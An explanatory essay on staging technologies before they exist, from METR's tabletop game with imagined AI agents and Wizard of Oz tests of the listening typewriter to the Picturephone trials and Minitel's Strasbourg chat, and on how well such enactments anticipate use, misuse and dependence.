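# Acting out AI capabilities before they exist: how well it anticipates use, misuse and dependence

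## What it means to act out a technology before it exists

Designers, researchers and officials sometimes act out a technology before anyone can build it, to see what people would do with it. In early 2026 three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent two hours doing their ordinary jobs as if they had AI agents as capable as those METR expected in 12 to 18 months. They worked through two pretend days in half-day turns, typing into a shared spreadsheet what they did each hour and what they told their imaginary agents to do. Everything else, including their email, stayed as it was that February. Their colleague Kwa (2026) ran the game and, where success was a matter of judgement, decided how well the agents had done. Kwa wanted METR to start learning how people work with such systems before METR depended on them.

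In an enactment, people act in a staged situation as if a technology that does not yet exist were present. It differs from a survey because people have to do something, and from an ordinary product test because some or all of the product is pretend. Designers use enactments because people's current habits and opinions are a poor guide to products that fit no current habit. Enactments produce observations, but it is less clear that they reveal misuse, dependence and wider social effects early enough for anyone to address them.

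### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harm only if they know about it while they can still change the technology, and he thought this rarely happens. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify interfering, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could still have changed the car's design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other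 things too.

An enactment is an attempt to get around this sequence by simulating the late stage during the early one. Collingridge would have expected little from it, because he thought prediction at the start of a technology's life was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to undo. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that the many people who cite the dilemma tend to leave out his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic.

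Croy's objection seems right. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone who cannot predict anything cannot tell how much to spend on it. An engineer in 1908 who had no idea that smog was coming could hardly have budgeted to monitor it. Croy adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could say far more about the likely effects of an electric car than people in 1908 could say about those of a petrol car. An enactment may therefore be worth its cost even if it gets the future wrong, as long as it helps a developer identify two or three things to watch after launch.

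Forty years of regulation also suggest that the dilemma is milder than it sounds, at least for some harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new machines often do damage through familiar substances, as when a novel engine emits gases that chemists already understand. The article's hard cases include risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. An AI assistant has both problems. Developers have no equivalent of chemistry for predicting what happens when millions of people start confiding in a chatbot, so there are fewer alternatives to acting it out than there would be in designing a boiler.

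### Methods of staging

In a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden person plays the part of a machine that nobody can build yet. The user behaves as any user would, often believing the machine is real. Researchers fake only the machine's competence, and they record the user's speed, mistakes and choice of words, and whether the user would want such a machine.

User enactments are looser. In *A Fieldwork of the Future with User Enactments* (Odom, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2012), ordinary people play themselves in a series of short, loosely scripted scenes, each built around a different possible product. Props stand in for the technology and researchers play the machine, as in a smart home made of foam board. The team watches what participants do and then asks them why. Some scenes deliberately cross a supposed social boundary to test whether it exists. The designers first built their scenes from a grid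 of the social risks they expected to matter. They dropped the grid after one study because the important issues kept emerging from comparisons across many scenes instead.

Elsden, Chatting and colleagues (2017), in *On Speculative Enactments*, complain that people in such scenes are arguably just playing along. They instead stage "speculative enactments", events in which the technology is imagined but the social consequences for participants are real. At a speed-dating evening, for example, single people exchange profiles of their personal data and might meet someone. Participants know which part is invented. The earliest of these projects, from 2010, started from a running pedometer then on sale that broadcast its wearer's data over an open wireless connection. Chatting imagined a hobby like train-spotting, in which people collect the data of passing runners, and hired two improvising actors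 to explore the idea over six sessions. They played shop assistants selling a cardboard "runner spotter", and a young mother using one on a park bench. Elsden and colleagues admit that less was at stake here than on a real date. From such events they keep recordings, interviews and the objects that participants made.

Design fiction involves little acting. It is an object, film or story that shows an imagined product in use and is made to prompt discussion, such as a furniture catalogue from a few years in the future. The maker fakes the product and the everyday world around it, and the audience looks on. If anyone records anything, it is what the audience says. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers who work on far-off futures seldom examine whether their scenarios are plausible.

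Constructive technology assessment (CTA) developed in the Netherlands and Denmark as a reform of technology assessment, the official practice of studying a technology's likely effects. Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe the change as a move away from assessing impacts and towards widening the design process. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, wants all interested parties involved early and throughout. Users, critics and developers therefore take part as themselves, with their real interests, but they discuss a fictional sociotechnical scenario, a written account of how a technology and the groups around it might develop together. The organisers record the arguments and, if the exercise succeeds, a change of plan.

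METR's game was a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game in which participants make decisions in an imagined situation run by a game master. Players may take their own jobs or somebody else's. The game master simulates how the world responds to their moves, and the record is a log of decisions and a discussion afterwards. One limit is that when the game master decides what the AI achieves, the AI can surprise people only in ways the game master has thought of.

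All of these methods face what *Evaluation of Prototypes and the Problem of Possible Futures* (Salovaara, Oulasvirta and Jacucci, 2017) calls the present–future gap. The test takes place among today's people and things, while the real product will live among others. Researchers can raise a test's fidelity, or how closely the staged technology and setting resemble the real thing, by adding props and actors or by removing present-day objects that would spoil the illusion, such as pens from a study of digital note-taking. But elaborate staging is expensive, so it tends to mean fewer participants or a shorter test.

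### Three meanings of "anticipate"

When people say an enactment anticipated something, they may mean that it predicted what would happen, showed what could happen, or changed what happened. Much of the disagreement about these methods comes from confusing these three claims, because evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

A forecast should be written down before the outcome, be specific enough to turn out wrong, and include a date and preferably a probability. There should also be several forecasts, since a single correct one may be luck. If a forecast is based on how participants behaved, they should resemble the people who will use the product. Hardly any enactment meets these conditions. Salovaara and colleagues distinguish prediction from projection, by which they mean interpreting what a staged study suggests about an envisioned future. They concede that the validity of a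 projection may become known only in retrospect, "if ever".

Discovery needs a much smaller sample, because one instance is enough to prove that something can happen. But researchers have to show that the behaviour came from the participants and the situation, not from the script. The finding should also be new, not a worry that is already widely reported. Nordmann defends preparing without forecasting in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power plant, and pilots rehearse engine failure in a thunderstorm, without claiming to know that these events are coming.

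But Nordmann would not extend the defence to technologies that promise to transform society. Drills work, he argues, because versions of the emergency have happened before. A transformed world has no precedent, and the people in it will have changed along with their tools, so we cannot judge the technology as they will. He would treat scenarios of such a world as proposals to like or dislike, not as predictions. He also blames the fixation on novelty for assessors' failure to foresee the rise of fracking, an old idea, when they expected the energy future to come from the latest science. This is a serious argument against enactments set in a distant, transformed society, but it has less force against METR's game, which moved one capability forward by a year or so and left the people as they were.

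Many practitioners claim only discovery, or less. Near Future Laboratory, a design studio, says on its page *What Is Speculative Design?* that the purpose of a speculative object is "not to predict but to explore". Elsden and colleagues likewise deny that their dating event was an attempt at forecasting. It would be unfair to fault such work for bad forecasts. But anyone who later cites it as an early warning is making a claim about discovery, and we can check whether the work included the harm, whether the harm was new at the time, and whether it later occurred.

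Showing that an enactment changed what happened requires a decision traceable to it and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. The scenario's accuracy hardly matters, because a CTA workshop could discuss one that never comes close to happening and still lead a firm to redesign its product for the better. Good evidence of this kind is rare, since firms do not usually record why they changed their plans.

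### Scoring an enactment afterwards

Where an enactment produced predictions, the results can be sorted into four groups. A hit is an effect that was foreseen and occurred, a miss is one that occurred but was not foreseen, and a false alarm is one that was foreseen but did not occur. The fourth group is predictions that nobody can check because they are too vague, have no date, or concern a technology that never arrived.

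Classroom 2000, a project of the 1990s, shows how the labels work. Researchers gave university students a tablet-like device for taking notes, years before students brought laptops and phones to lectures. Salovaara and colleagues compare the results with what happened in later classrooms. The trials found that the device helped students who do not normally take notes, and later research supported this, so it counts as a hit. The trials missed that networked devices would distract students from the lecture, which became the main problem. This miss was a result of the staging, because the trial devices did only one thing and had nothing on them to distract students.

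If H, M and F are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, then H/(H+M) is the share of real effects that the exercise caught, and H/(H+F) is the share of its warnings that came true. Both are needed because a workshop that warned of everything would score perfectly on the first. No one can calculate an overall accuracy rate, because that would require counting an endless list of harms that nobody foresaw and that never happened. Even M depends on who lists the effects afterwards. With only a handful of claims per case, the fractions are more useful for making evaluators check predictions systematically than as statistical estimates.

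A warning that people heed is easy to mistake for a false alarm, because if they act on it and the harm doesn't happen, the prediction appears to have failed. In the 1970s nuclear power was the leading example of a catastrophic risk beyond ordinary management. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths from the Three Mile Island accident at zero and those from Chernobyl at about 4,000, which is terrible but far from the cataclysm that people had expected. The critics may have exaggerated, but the article attributes the safety record partly to layers of protection in equipment, procedures and training, and partly to nearly everyone accepting the need for control. If so, people's fear of nuclear power helped produce the safety record that now makes their fear look excessive.

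The excuse is also easy to abuse, since anyone whose warning did not come true can claim that people listened. It should count only when someone can name the precaution that followed the warning and explain how it would have prevented the harm. Correct predictions have a similar weakness. Salovaara and colleagues note that an insightful study may help create the future it depicts, as they think the computing visions of the 1990s did by steering later research.

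Three of the effects an enactment might reveal matter most for AI, and each is hard to stage for a different reason. Misuse is use that harms others or breaks the rules under which a system is offered. Volunteers have little motive to misuse a system while a researcher watches, and a small group is unlikely to include a rare abuser. Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other people, skills or activities. It takes weeks or months to form, but most enactments last from a few minutes to an evening. Social effects arise when a great many people have a technology and adjust to one another's use of it, and an enactment cannot include a whole society.

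## Speech typing tested with a hidden typist, 1983 to 1990

Dictating a letter to a machine is easier to act out than misuse or dependence, because one person can find out within an hour whether the machine helps. In the early 1980s engineers used the name "listening typewriter" for a machine that would put words on a screen as the author spoke them. Nobody could yet build a good one, because recognisers knew few words and worked best when the speaker paused after each one. A company considering selling a listening typewriter needed to know which of these limits its customers would accept.

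### IBM's pretend typewriter

*Composing Letters with a Simulated Listening Typewriter* (1983) describes an experiment by three IBM researchers, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz. Office workers dictated letters and watched their words appear on a screen as a hidden typist keyed them in. The researchers varied whether the simulated machine could recognize 1,000 words, 5,000 words or any word, and whether participants spoke in isolated words or connected speech. Some participants had never dictated before, while others did so regularly. The researchers compared the results with handwriting and conventional dictation.

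Composing letters by dictation was slow. Murray, Arnott and colleagues (1990), reporting later tests at the University of Dundee in *Experiments with a Fullspeed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, treat Gould's novice dictators as roughly equal to their own, who managed about 11 words a minute. People talk more than ten times as fast, but someone composing a letter also has to think, change their mind and correct mistakes, and the same is true when writing by hand. Gould and his colleagues therefore concluded that people would probably compose letters with a listening typewriter "at least as efficiently as with traditional methods", even on first use. They thought a machine that needed a pause after every word could still be useful if its vocabulary was large.

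This is a conditional forecast of what people would do with a machine of a given quality, and it does not predict when anyone would build one. It also rests on one measure, the speed at which people new to the machine composed letters.

### Kelley's six steps

Gould also sponsored the dissertation that gave the method its name. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) recalls coining the term around 1980 as a student at Johns Hopkins University, where a curtain hid him from the participants. Others in the laboratory had already put an experimenter between the user and the computer. Kelley added the step of using the experimenter's interventions to build the software that would replace the experimenter.

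The software was a calendar program called CAL, which accepted typed English from people who had hardly touched a computer. Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, sets out six steps:

1. Interview 23 business professionals about how they keep their appointments.
2. Write the functions that store and retrieve appointments, with no ability to understand language.
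3. Let people type to the "program" while the experimenter does all the understanding.
4. Use what those people typed to write a first, crude language processor.
5. Have 15 more people use the program, with the experimenter stepping in whenever it fails. After each session, add the words and phrases that it missed, and intervene less as it improves.
6. Test the finished program on six new people with no human help.

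The vocabulary leveled off much sooner than Kelley expected. After about ten one-hour sessions, each newcomer used only one or two words that nobody else had used. People keeping a calendar evidently say much the same things, so a simple program that matched key words and phrases could handle their requests.

In the final test, six people stored 87 appointments. The program got three wrong without anyone noticing, all because one participant typed "630" instead of "6:30". That is a success rate of 97 percent. When Kelley also counted two errors that the user caught, two requests that the program abandoned and five that it handled only after a clarifying question, the rate fell to 86 percent. Both rates were very good for such a simple program, but each person used it for only about an hour, and Kelley wrote that a longer study would be needed to learn how well it worked for dedicated users.

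Some of what Kelley learned had nothing to do with language. The interviews showed that people refused to say when a future appointment would end, which ruled out a program that required an end time. After the sessions, three participants still preferred paper, nine praised CAL highly, and seven would use it only with changes such as portable terminals or daily printouts. The request for portable terminals looks shrewd now, because a calendar is of limited use if it stays on a desk. It came from asking people about their own lives after they had tried the program, and it could easily have been dismissed as a minor complaint.

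### The Dundee replication

Newell and his colleagues at Dundee suspected that IBM's typist had distorted the result. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987) point out in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines* that a good typist manages 60 to 70 words a minute, while people usually talk at 150 to 200. Participants may have dictated slowly because the simulated machine was slow. The Dundee team replaced the typist with a trained operator of a Palantype, a shorthand keyboard fast enough to keep up with speech. The operator listened through earphones in another room, and a computer converted the shorthand into ordinary spelling with about 95 percent accuracy. The user sat in a normal-looking office with a large screen, a microphone and no keyboard.

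Between 1986 and 1990 the team ran two pilot and eight formal experiments. The table gives composition rates, in words of finished text per minute, from the experiments most relevant to Gould's conclusion.

| What people did | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Dictated, with only basic editing commands | 7.9 |
| Dictated, after the researchers told them to ignore errors (22 people) | 10.9 |
| Wrote by hand (the same 22 people) | 17.9 |
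| Dictated and edited by spoken English commands (5 retired executives) | 4.6 |
| Dictated, moving the cursor by voice (6 people) | 5.1 |
| Dictated, moving the cursor by touch screen (the same 6 people) | 7.9 |

Removing the speed limit hardly helped. In the first experiment, users of the faster system composed more slowly than Gould's participants had with a typist. The Dundee team guessed that people were speaking a word or two at a time to avoid having to go back and correct mistakes, so in one condition of the next experiment they removed most of the editing commands. People spoke more slowly without them, at 21.5 words a minute compared with 27.0, apparently because they could no longer correct mistakes.

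In the last experiment, 11 people wrote documents with the speech system, a simple text editor, their usual word processor and a dictating machine. The speech system was the slowest. Only 21 percent of the words people spoke to it ended up in the finished document, compared with 68 percent of key presses on the simple editor. They made about 44 edits per document with the speech system and 15 with the simple editor. Those who dictated first and corrected afterwards spent about 5 minutes dictating and 17 minutes editing.

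Users mostly had trouble pointing to text by voice. Saying "Capitalise the first letter of the second paragraph" is clumsier than touching the letter. Letting users phrase commands however they liked made things worse, because they could not tell which phrasings would work, and the team compared the experience to Russian roulette. Some users also muttered asides, which appeared on the screen as text and had to be deleted.

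The Dundee team concluded that a speech-only typewriter would be acceptable only where hands-free input was absolutely essential. They wanted recognition accuracy above 95 percent, substantial training for users, and a mouse or touch screen for moving around the text. IBM's conclusion was far more favourable, although people dictated at similar speeds in both studies. Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison with handwriting. Dundee's students wrote document summaries by hand at 17.9 words a minute, faster than people dictated in either study. Summarising is probably easier than composing a letter from nothing, and students get more practice with a pen than office workers do, so neither team's comparison shows what a typical buyer would have experienced.

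### Knowing about the human

In the first Dundee experiment, the researchers told half the participants about the shorthand operator and let the rest think they were talking to a working machine. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), the team's journal article, describes this knowledge as an important variable in its abstract. Participants who knew about the operator rated the system higher and were more impressed by it.

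Murray and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps people forgive errors when they know a person is struggling to keep up, but judge the system as a finished product when they believe it is one. Or the people who knew may have admired the shorthand, which was impressive. Colleagues, managers and funders are the people who most often see how a simulation works, and this result suggests that they will be too enthusiastic about it. The result is also a problem for any enactment whose participants know what is pretend, although one experiment on one product can't show how general the effect is.

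Other measures of enthusiasm were just as unreliable. Newell and colleagues describe a test by Johnson, who showed potential customers a video of someone apparently using a listening typewriter. Viewers valued the machine much more right after the video than after discussing it with one another. At Dundee, the retired executives composed at under five words a minute but still rated the system "better than writing". They had enjoyed the challenge of mastering it. Users also misjudged how they spent their time. In one experiment they believed that editing took longer than dictating, but the people whom the researchers timed spent longer dictating.

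Researchers disagree about how hard the deception is to keep up. None of Kelley's participants seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, despite occasional human spelling mistakes. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg argue in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993) that the deception is hard to sustain because people, unlike computers, type slowly and inconsistently. They gave their hidden operator menus with about 40 pages of ready-made answers, and for some applications ran 20 to 40 pilot studies before they were satisfied. They did this because people adjust their language to whomever they think they are addressing, so a participant who sees through the trick stops producing the data the researchers need.

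### From the simulation to the dictation app

The Dundee simulation was a good predictor of how fast people would compose with real speech products. With a human doing the recognition, people had composed at 5 to 13 words a minute. An IBM research abstract, *How productivity improves in hands free continuous dictation tasks*, cites studies from 1999 and 2001, a decade later, in which people composing with speech software managed only 8 to 15. The simulation was also useful because it traced the slowness to composing and correcting, which better recognition alone would not fix.

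The forecast about where speech would catch on also stayed accurate for a long time. *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, a 1994 review, found the clearest gains among people whose hands or eyes were busy. Parcel sorters who spoke city names were 37 percent faster than those who pressed keys, but the advantage disappeared when their hands were free. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Typist Experiment* that speech was still not nearly as widely accepted as typing, even though most mobile devices could recognise it. To find out what dictation software should do, they ran their own enactment, in which ten pairs of people played author and typist.

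By 2026, millions of people were using the dictation app Wispr Flow for messages, email and computer code, according to *Canto* (2026), Wispr's announcement of a new speech model. They used it at their desks, on commutes and in busy offices. This is the company's account of its own success, but *Wispr Flow Has Transformed Modern Communication* (Anderson, 2026) also reports a wave of rival products. When the company asked its critics what was wrong with the software, more than 700 people replied, according to *Wispr Flow asked its haters what was wrong* (Vargas, 2026). Vargas thought the promised improvements in reliability were still unproven.

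Most of these people have free hands and a keyboard within reach, conditions in which the Dundee team expected speech to fail. At least three of the assumptions behind their conclusion had changed.

The Dundee work compared dictation with handwriting and a desk keyboard, but much writing now happens on phones, where typing is slower. Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) cite an earlier finding that people copy short phrases into a smartphone nearly three times as fast by speaking as by typing. When they tested people composing their own text, speech was still faster, but by a smaller margin, as the Dundee results would suggest. The 1994 review predicted that portable devices would become too small for a keyboard, leaving users with a pen and their voice. Devices did shrink, but people were willing to type on touchscreens with their thumbs.

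The software also began to edit. *Wispr Flow* (2026), nurguteszeug's review on a personal website, describes talking with "um", pauses and restarted sentences and getting back clean prose. This removes much of the correcting that took up 17 minutes per document at Dundee. The reviewer still does the pointing by hand, placing the cursor and pressing a shortcut before speaking. Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted the Dundee verdict on speech-only machines, because the successful product mixes speech with manual pointing, and the Dundee team had recommended a mixture.

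The third change is who receives the text. The reviewer mostly talks to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and stop to ask questions. A proper answer took five sentences to type, so the reviewer used to accept whichever of the agent's options was closest. Speaking made the full answer worth giving. An instruction to an agent mainly needs to be complete, not polished like a business letter to a customer, and talking is a good way to make it complete. A 1983 test of letter writing could not have included this use.

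The Dundee researchers missed a chance to test editing. In 1987 Newell and colleagues warned that people who said they wanted a listening typewriter might be imagining an ideal secretary, who writes what the author meant to say rather than what the author actually said. They treated this as a misunderstanding that would lead to disappointment, but the ideal secretary is a fair description of what the 2026 software does. The hidden operator could have edited the text in this way, but the researchers asked for a verbatim record because they were simulating the machines they thought engineers might build. As in METR's game, the simulation was limited by what the people running it expected. If they had run one condition in which the operator tidied the text, they might have learned that users needed an editor more than a faster recogniser.

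The Dundee team also missed a social effect because every participant sat alone in an office. They noted that they had not studied how colleagues would react to someone dictating nearby, and they thought the reaction might put users off. Judging by Wispr's account, it has not stopped people from dictating in busy offices. But speech recognition is now also used on colleagues' speech. Sharma (2026), in *The AI dictation app everyone is talking about*, describes a Wispr tool that records meetings, identifies speakers by name and lets users search what everyone said. A test with one speaker cannot show whether people at a meeting agree to this or speak differently because of it.

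### When the hidden human never leaves

Kelley's procedure is complete only when the program works without the experimenter. Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, argues that research on how people interact with robots has largely lost this last step. A hidden operator supplies whatever ability the robot lacks, such as working out what another person believes. The researchers report how users responded, then move on to another imagined scenario. Nobody builds the ability, because everyone assumes that somebody eventually will. Thill's example is the waiter robot. Many studies have examined how diners would like one to behave, but the robots in actual restaurants seem to owe these studies very little. They carry trays and barely interact socially. Thill does mention one revival of the older practice, a proposal by Williams and colleagues to use language models as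 temporary stand-ins for robot abilities, which developers would later replace.

The criticism is a good one, but it oversimplifies the history a little. Software never replaced Gould's typist or Dundee's shorthand operator either. Both teams wanted to find out whether a speech recogniser would be worth having and how good it would have to be, rather than to build one. The Dundee team's answer was largely correct for the following decade, so a simulation can be useful even if software never replaces the human.

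Those studies simulated a clearly defined machine, which many robot studies seem not to do. Gould specified the vocabulary and whether users had to pause. The Dundee team knew their operator's accuracy and compared the result with a pen, a keyboard and a dictating machine. Without such limits, participants respond to the hidden person's ordinary human intelligence. *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, a 2022 review of methods, warns that such a study partly becomes communication between two people through a mechanical puppet, and can leave participants with false expectations of what machines can do. Researchers can reduce the problem in robot studies by writing down in advance what the operator is allowed to understand, and by testing the robot against whatever people would otherwise use.

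## Video calls and online chat before mass adoption: Picturephone and Minitel

The Picturephone and the Minitel both worked when members of the public first tried them, so neither needed a hidden typist. The Picturephone was a video telephone that AT&T, which then ran most of the American phone system, showed in 1964 and sold from 1970. The Minitel was a small screen and keyboard that France's telephone authority, the DGT, began placing in homes in 1981 so that people could look things up over the phone line. Early users of both machines had few other owners to communicate with. AT&T asked people how they liked the Picturephone and badly overestimated demand. In France, people in one local trial found a use that the system's planners had not designed, and it became a large business.

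### Ten minutes at the World's Fair

On April 20, 1964, a call linked the New York World's Fair to Disneyland in California, and visitors to both could then try the Picturephone. The booths were good advertising, but AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, also meant them as an experiment. In an article reprinted in Click Americana's *See the revolutionary Picturephone*, Arthur Hall, who headed television engineering at Bell Labs, wrote that the designers needed to know what customers would want "after the novelty has worn off".

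The fair was a poor test of demand for the Picturephone. According to Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the laboratory's magazine from 1969, staff picked visitors at random, gave each about ten minutes on the machine and then interviewed them. Nearly 700 people took part. *Our love affair with the videophone* reports that most rated the Picturephone highly and 45 percent saw a need for it at home. According to a history of Bell Labs quoted in Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research*, a majority saw a need for it in their business, and 29 percent said they would be interested even at $60 to $80 a month. AT&T's own report called the reaction "generally favorable".

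Not every account agrees. *worlds first videophone system 1964* (2008) describes the findings as discouraging, because people thought the set too bulky, the controls unfriendly and the picture too small. Both accounts could be true, since people can dislike a machine and still like the idea of it. Engineers also knew how to fix hardware problems, and Bell Labs did redesign the set, but a redesign could not fix a lack of interest.

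AT&T soon got a second measure of demand. In June 1964 it opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a caller could talk to someone at a booth in another of the cities. Three minutes cost between $16 and $27. About 70 people used the booths in the first six months, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*. AT&T halved the price in 1965, but Ollig (2014) reports that use did not rise. The booths were a harsh test, since both people had to travel to make a call. Even so, a company that wanted to know about paying customers should have given more weight to the 70 than to the 700.

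The customers who did well with the booths were mostly selling things. A hat salesman in New York showed his new line of children's play hats to a buyer in Chicago and took an order for $18,000. A toy company reported a fourfold increase in orders for one item. These stories come from AT&T's own magazine, which had no reason to print failures, but the callers in them were using the camera to show goods.

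### What the office trials found

Bell Labs knew that conditions at a fairground differed from those in an office, so it followed up with longer trials. In July 1965 about 35 employees of Union Carbide, a chemicals company, got sets on their desks in New York and Chicago. AT&T began a trial at its own headquarters that December and extended it to three Bell Labs sites in 1967. In February 1969 the engineering company Westinghouse took 41 sets for its offices in Pittsburgh and New York. Bell Labs described these users as enthusiastic.

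A trial lasting months should reveal more than ten minutes at a fair. These trials produced two useful findings, but AT&T seems to have given little weight to either.

The first came from Rudi Kompfner, a Bell Labs engineer, who put a still photograph of himself in front of his Picturephone so that he could walk around his office during a call. The person at the other end saw him looking attentive throughout. The story is good evidence because even someone at the laboratory that invented the machine found being on camera enough of a nuisance to fake it. The designers already knew that some people would not want to be seen, so they included a button that replaced the caller's picture with a pattern of bars. They treated this as a problem for the occasional caller, "a frequent concern of housewives", but it also affected their own colleagues.

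Julius Molnar, Bell Labs' executive vice president, wrote in 1969 that most newcomers expected to use the Picturephone to show objects or papers, or else worried about how they looked. He thought both reactions went away with regular use, as people learned that the real value lay in seeing the other person's face. But the regular users he had in mind worked for Bell Labs and AT&T, and the newcomers' interest in showing papers turned out to be a better guide to demand. A. Michael Noll, a former Bell Labs engineer whose writing is collected in NYU's *The PicturePhone*, says AT&T's original research found that businesses needed visual communication mostly for graphics, a need the fax machine later met. The redesigned Picturephone could point its camera at the desk, but it captured an area of only 5 by 5.5 inches, and typed text was barely legible.

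Noll explains this by arguing that a large company can't study its own product objectively once senior managers have committed to it. In 1968 the president of Bell Labs said that scepticism about the Picturephone merely repeated the scepticism Alexander Graham Bell had faced. Molnar predicted that the Picturephone would displace the telephone before the end of the century and help relieve city traffic. People who talk like this are unlikely to commission a study that could stop the project. Noll is a participant with a strong opinion, but the way Molnar explained away the newcomers' reactions fits his account.

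### Pittsburgh, 1970

Commercial service began in Pittsburgh on July 1, 1970, with eight companies. Installation cost $150 and service cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020). That was at least twice what 29 percent had found interesting at the fair. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s.

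After a year there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh. In March 1972 Molnar told his department heads that the city had eight paying customers with 30 sets, while Chicago, after a vigorous sales campaign and a 50 percent discount, had 46 customers with 166. AT&T gave up on national marketing in 1973. By July 1974 Pittsburgh had five sets left, according to BizTech (2017), which draws on AT&T's account. The whole country had 453 that year, according to *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), which cites a history by Kenneth Lipartito. AT&T had spent about $500 million on research and development between 1966 and 1973.

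The launch went differently from the trials partly because AT&T launched a different product. The Union Carbide and Westinghouse trials connected colleagues in different cities, who could otherwise meet only by travelling, but the Pittsburgh service had no long-distance calls. New York was due to open at the same time but withdrew because of problems with its network. Pittsburgh subscribers could therefore make video calls only to other people in Pittsburgh, who were the easiest to visit in person.

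The price was also hard to cut because the picture took up about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the voice. Each set needed three pairs of wires where a telephone needed one, with equipment about every mile to restore the signal. One Picturephone call displaced 400 ordinary calls on the microwave links that carried long-distance calls. Bell Labs hoped to send only the parts of the picture that changed from one frame to the next, which is broadly how video compression works today, but the equipment this required was too complicated in 1969.

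Visitors to the fair also didn't experience the shortage of other owners, because there was always someone in the other booth. The United States had more than 100 million telephones in 1970, so even if AT&T had reached 100,000 Picturephone sets, on average only about one in a thousand of the people a caller phoned would have owned one. Someone who regularly phoned 50 people could expect to see 0.05 of them. Businesses could do better by equipping offices that often talked to each other, but households could not. Visitors who said the Picturephone would be useful at home were not imagining that nobody they called would have one.

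Historians and former insiders disagree about which of these problems mattered most. In *On the persistence of lackluster demand* (2004), Wymbs and Schnaars blame the cost, a weak economy, too few other owners, the lack of a real need and people's dislike of being watched. Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, says technology and cost had little to do with the failure. In his view, the picture added almost nothing to a phone call and made it worse for some people. This is hard to test, because AT&T never offered the service cheaply to people whose friends had it. Lipartito (2003), in *Picturephone and the information age*, thinks AT&T failed to recruit an initial group of enthusiasts, but that its idea of a single network carrying voice, data, text and video was sound and survives in the internet.

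### The Strasbourg help channel

Before the Minitel, France had long had a bad telephone system. *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020) describes how the DGT, having finally repaired it, wanted to lead in the next technology, videotex, so that it would not have to catch up again. Videotex sends pages of text from a central computer to a screen in the home. The planners saw it as a way to distribute information, and expected people to look up phone numbers, read news, check train times, and perhaps order goods or see their bank balance.

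The showcase trial began in July 1981 in Vélizy, a suburb of Paris, and neighbouring towns, where about 2,500 households could use videotex services. In Strasbourg, the regional newspaper *Dernières Nouvelles d'Alsace* ran a smaller service called Gretel, whose operators had a channel for messaging users who got stuck. As the story usually goes, around 1982 some users worked out how to use this channel to write to one another. The operators saw how much people liked it and made live chat a regular part of the service.

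Other companies copied it. From 1984 the DGT charged for such services by the minute through the telephone bill and passed part of the money to the provider. Callers could therefore chat under a false name without opening an account or giving a card number. Many of the new services were sexual ones, which the French called *messageries roses*, or pink messages. By 1985 games and messaging made up 42 percent of Minitel traffic. That summer the load brought down the national data network, which banks and other businesses also used.

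Besides chat, free terminals helped the Minitel spread. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* points out that nobody would want a terminal with no services, and nobody would build services for an empty network. The DGT solved this problem by lending terminals to users at no charge. According to *the teletel minitel system in france*, it had lent 1.146 million of the 1.3 million terminals in use at the end of 1985. AT&T, by contrast, had charged its Pittsburgh customers to join a nearly empty network. Free terminals don't explain what people did with them, however. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues in *From Information to Communication* that the French used only technology that was also available in the countries where videotex failed, and that social inventions made the difference.

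### Liking and repurposing

The interviews at the fair measured whether people liked a use that AT&T had already chosen. Visitors could say whether they liked seeing someone's face during a call, but in ten minutes with a stranger they had no chance to discover another use or get bored with this one. Saying that a Picturephone would be handy also committed them to nothing, and it was easy to agree with a friendly interviewer beside an exciting machine. The retired executives at Dundee were similarly generous in judging the speech typewriter.

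The Strasbourg trial measured something different because people used the system at home, in their own time, with no set task. At least three other conditions seem to have mattered. Users could reach one another, not just the newspaper's computer. The software was loose enough that a channel built for one purpose could serve another. The operators also noticed the odd behaviour and tolerated it rather than treating it as a fault. If they had blocked this use of the help channel in the first week, the trial would have measured how often people read the news and missed their interest in messaging each other.

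A long trial is therefore not enough to reveal unplanned uses. The office trials of the Picturephone ran for months, but the sets could do little besides show a face. Kompfner did find an unplanned use for his camera, but it was a way to avoid the planned one, and it apparently changed nothing.

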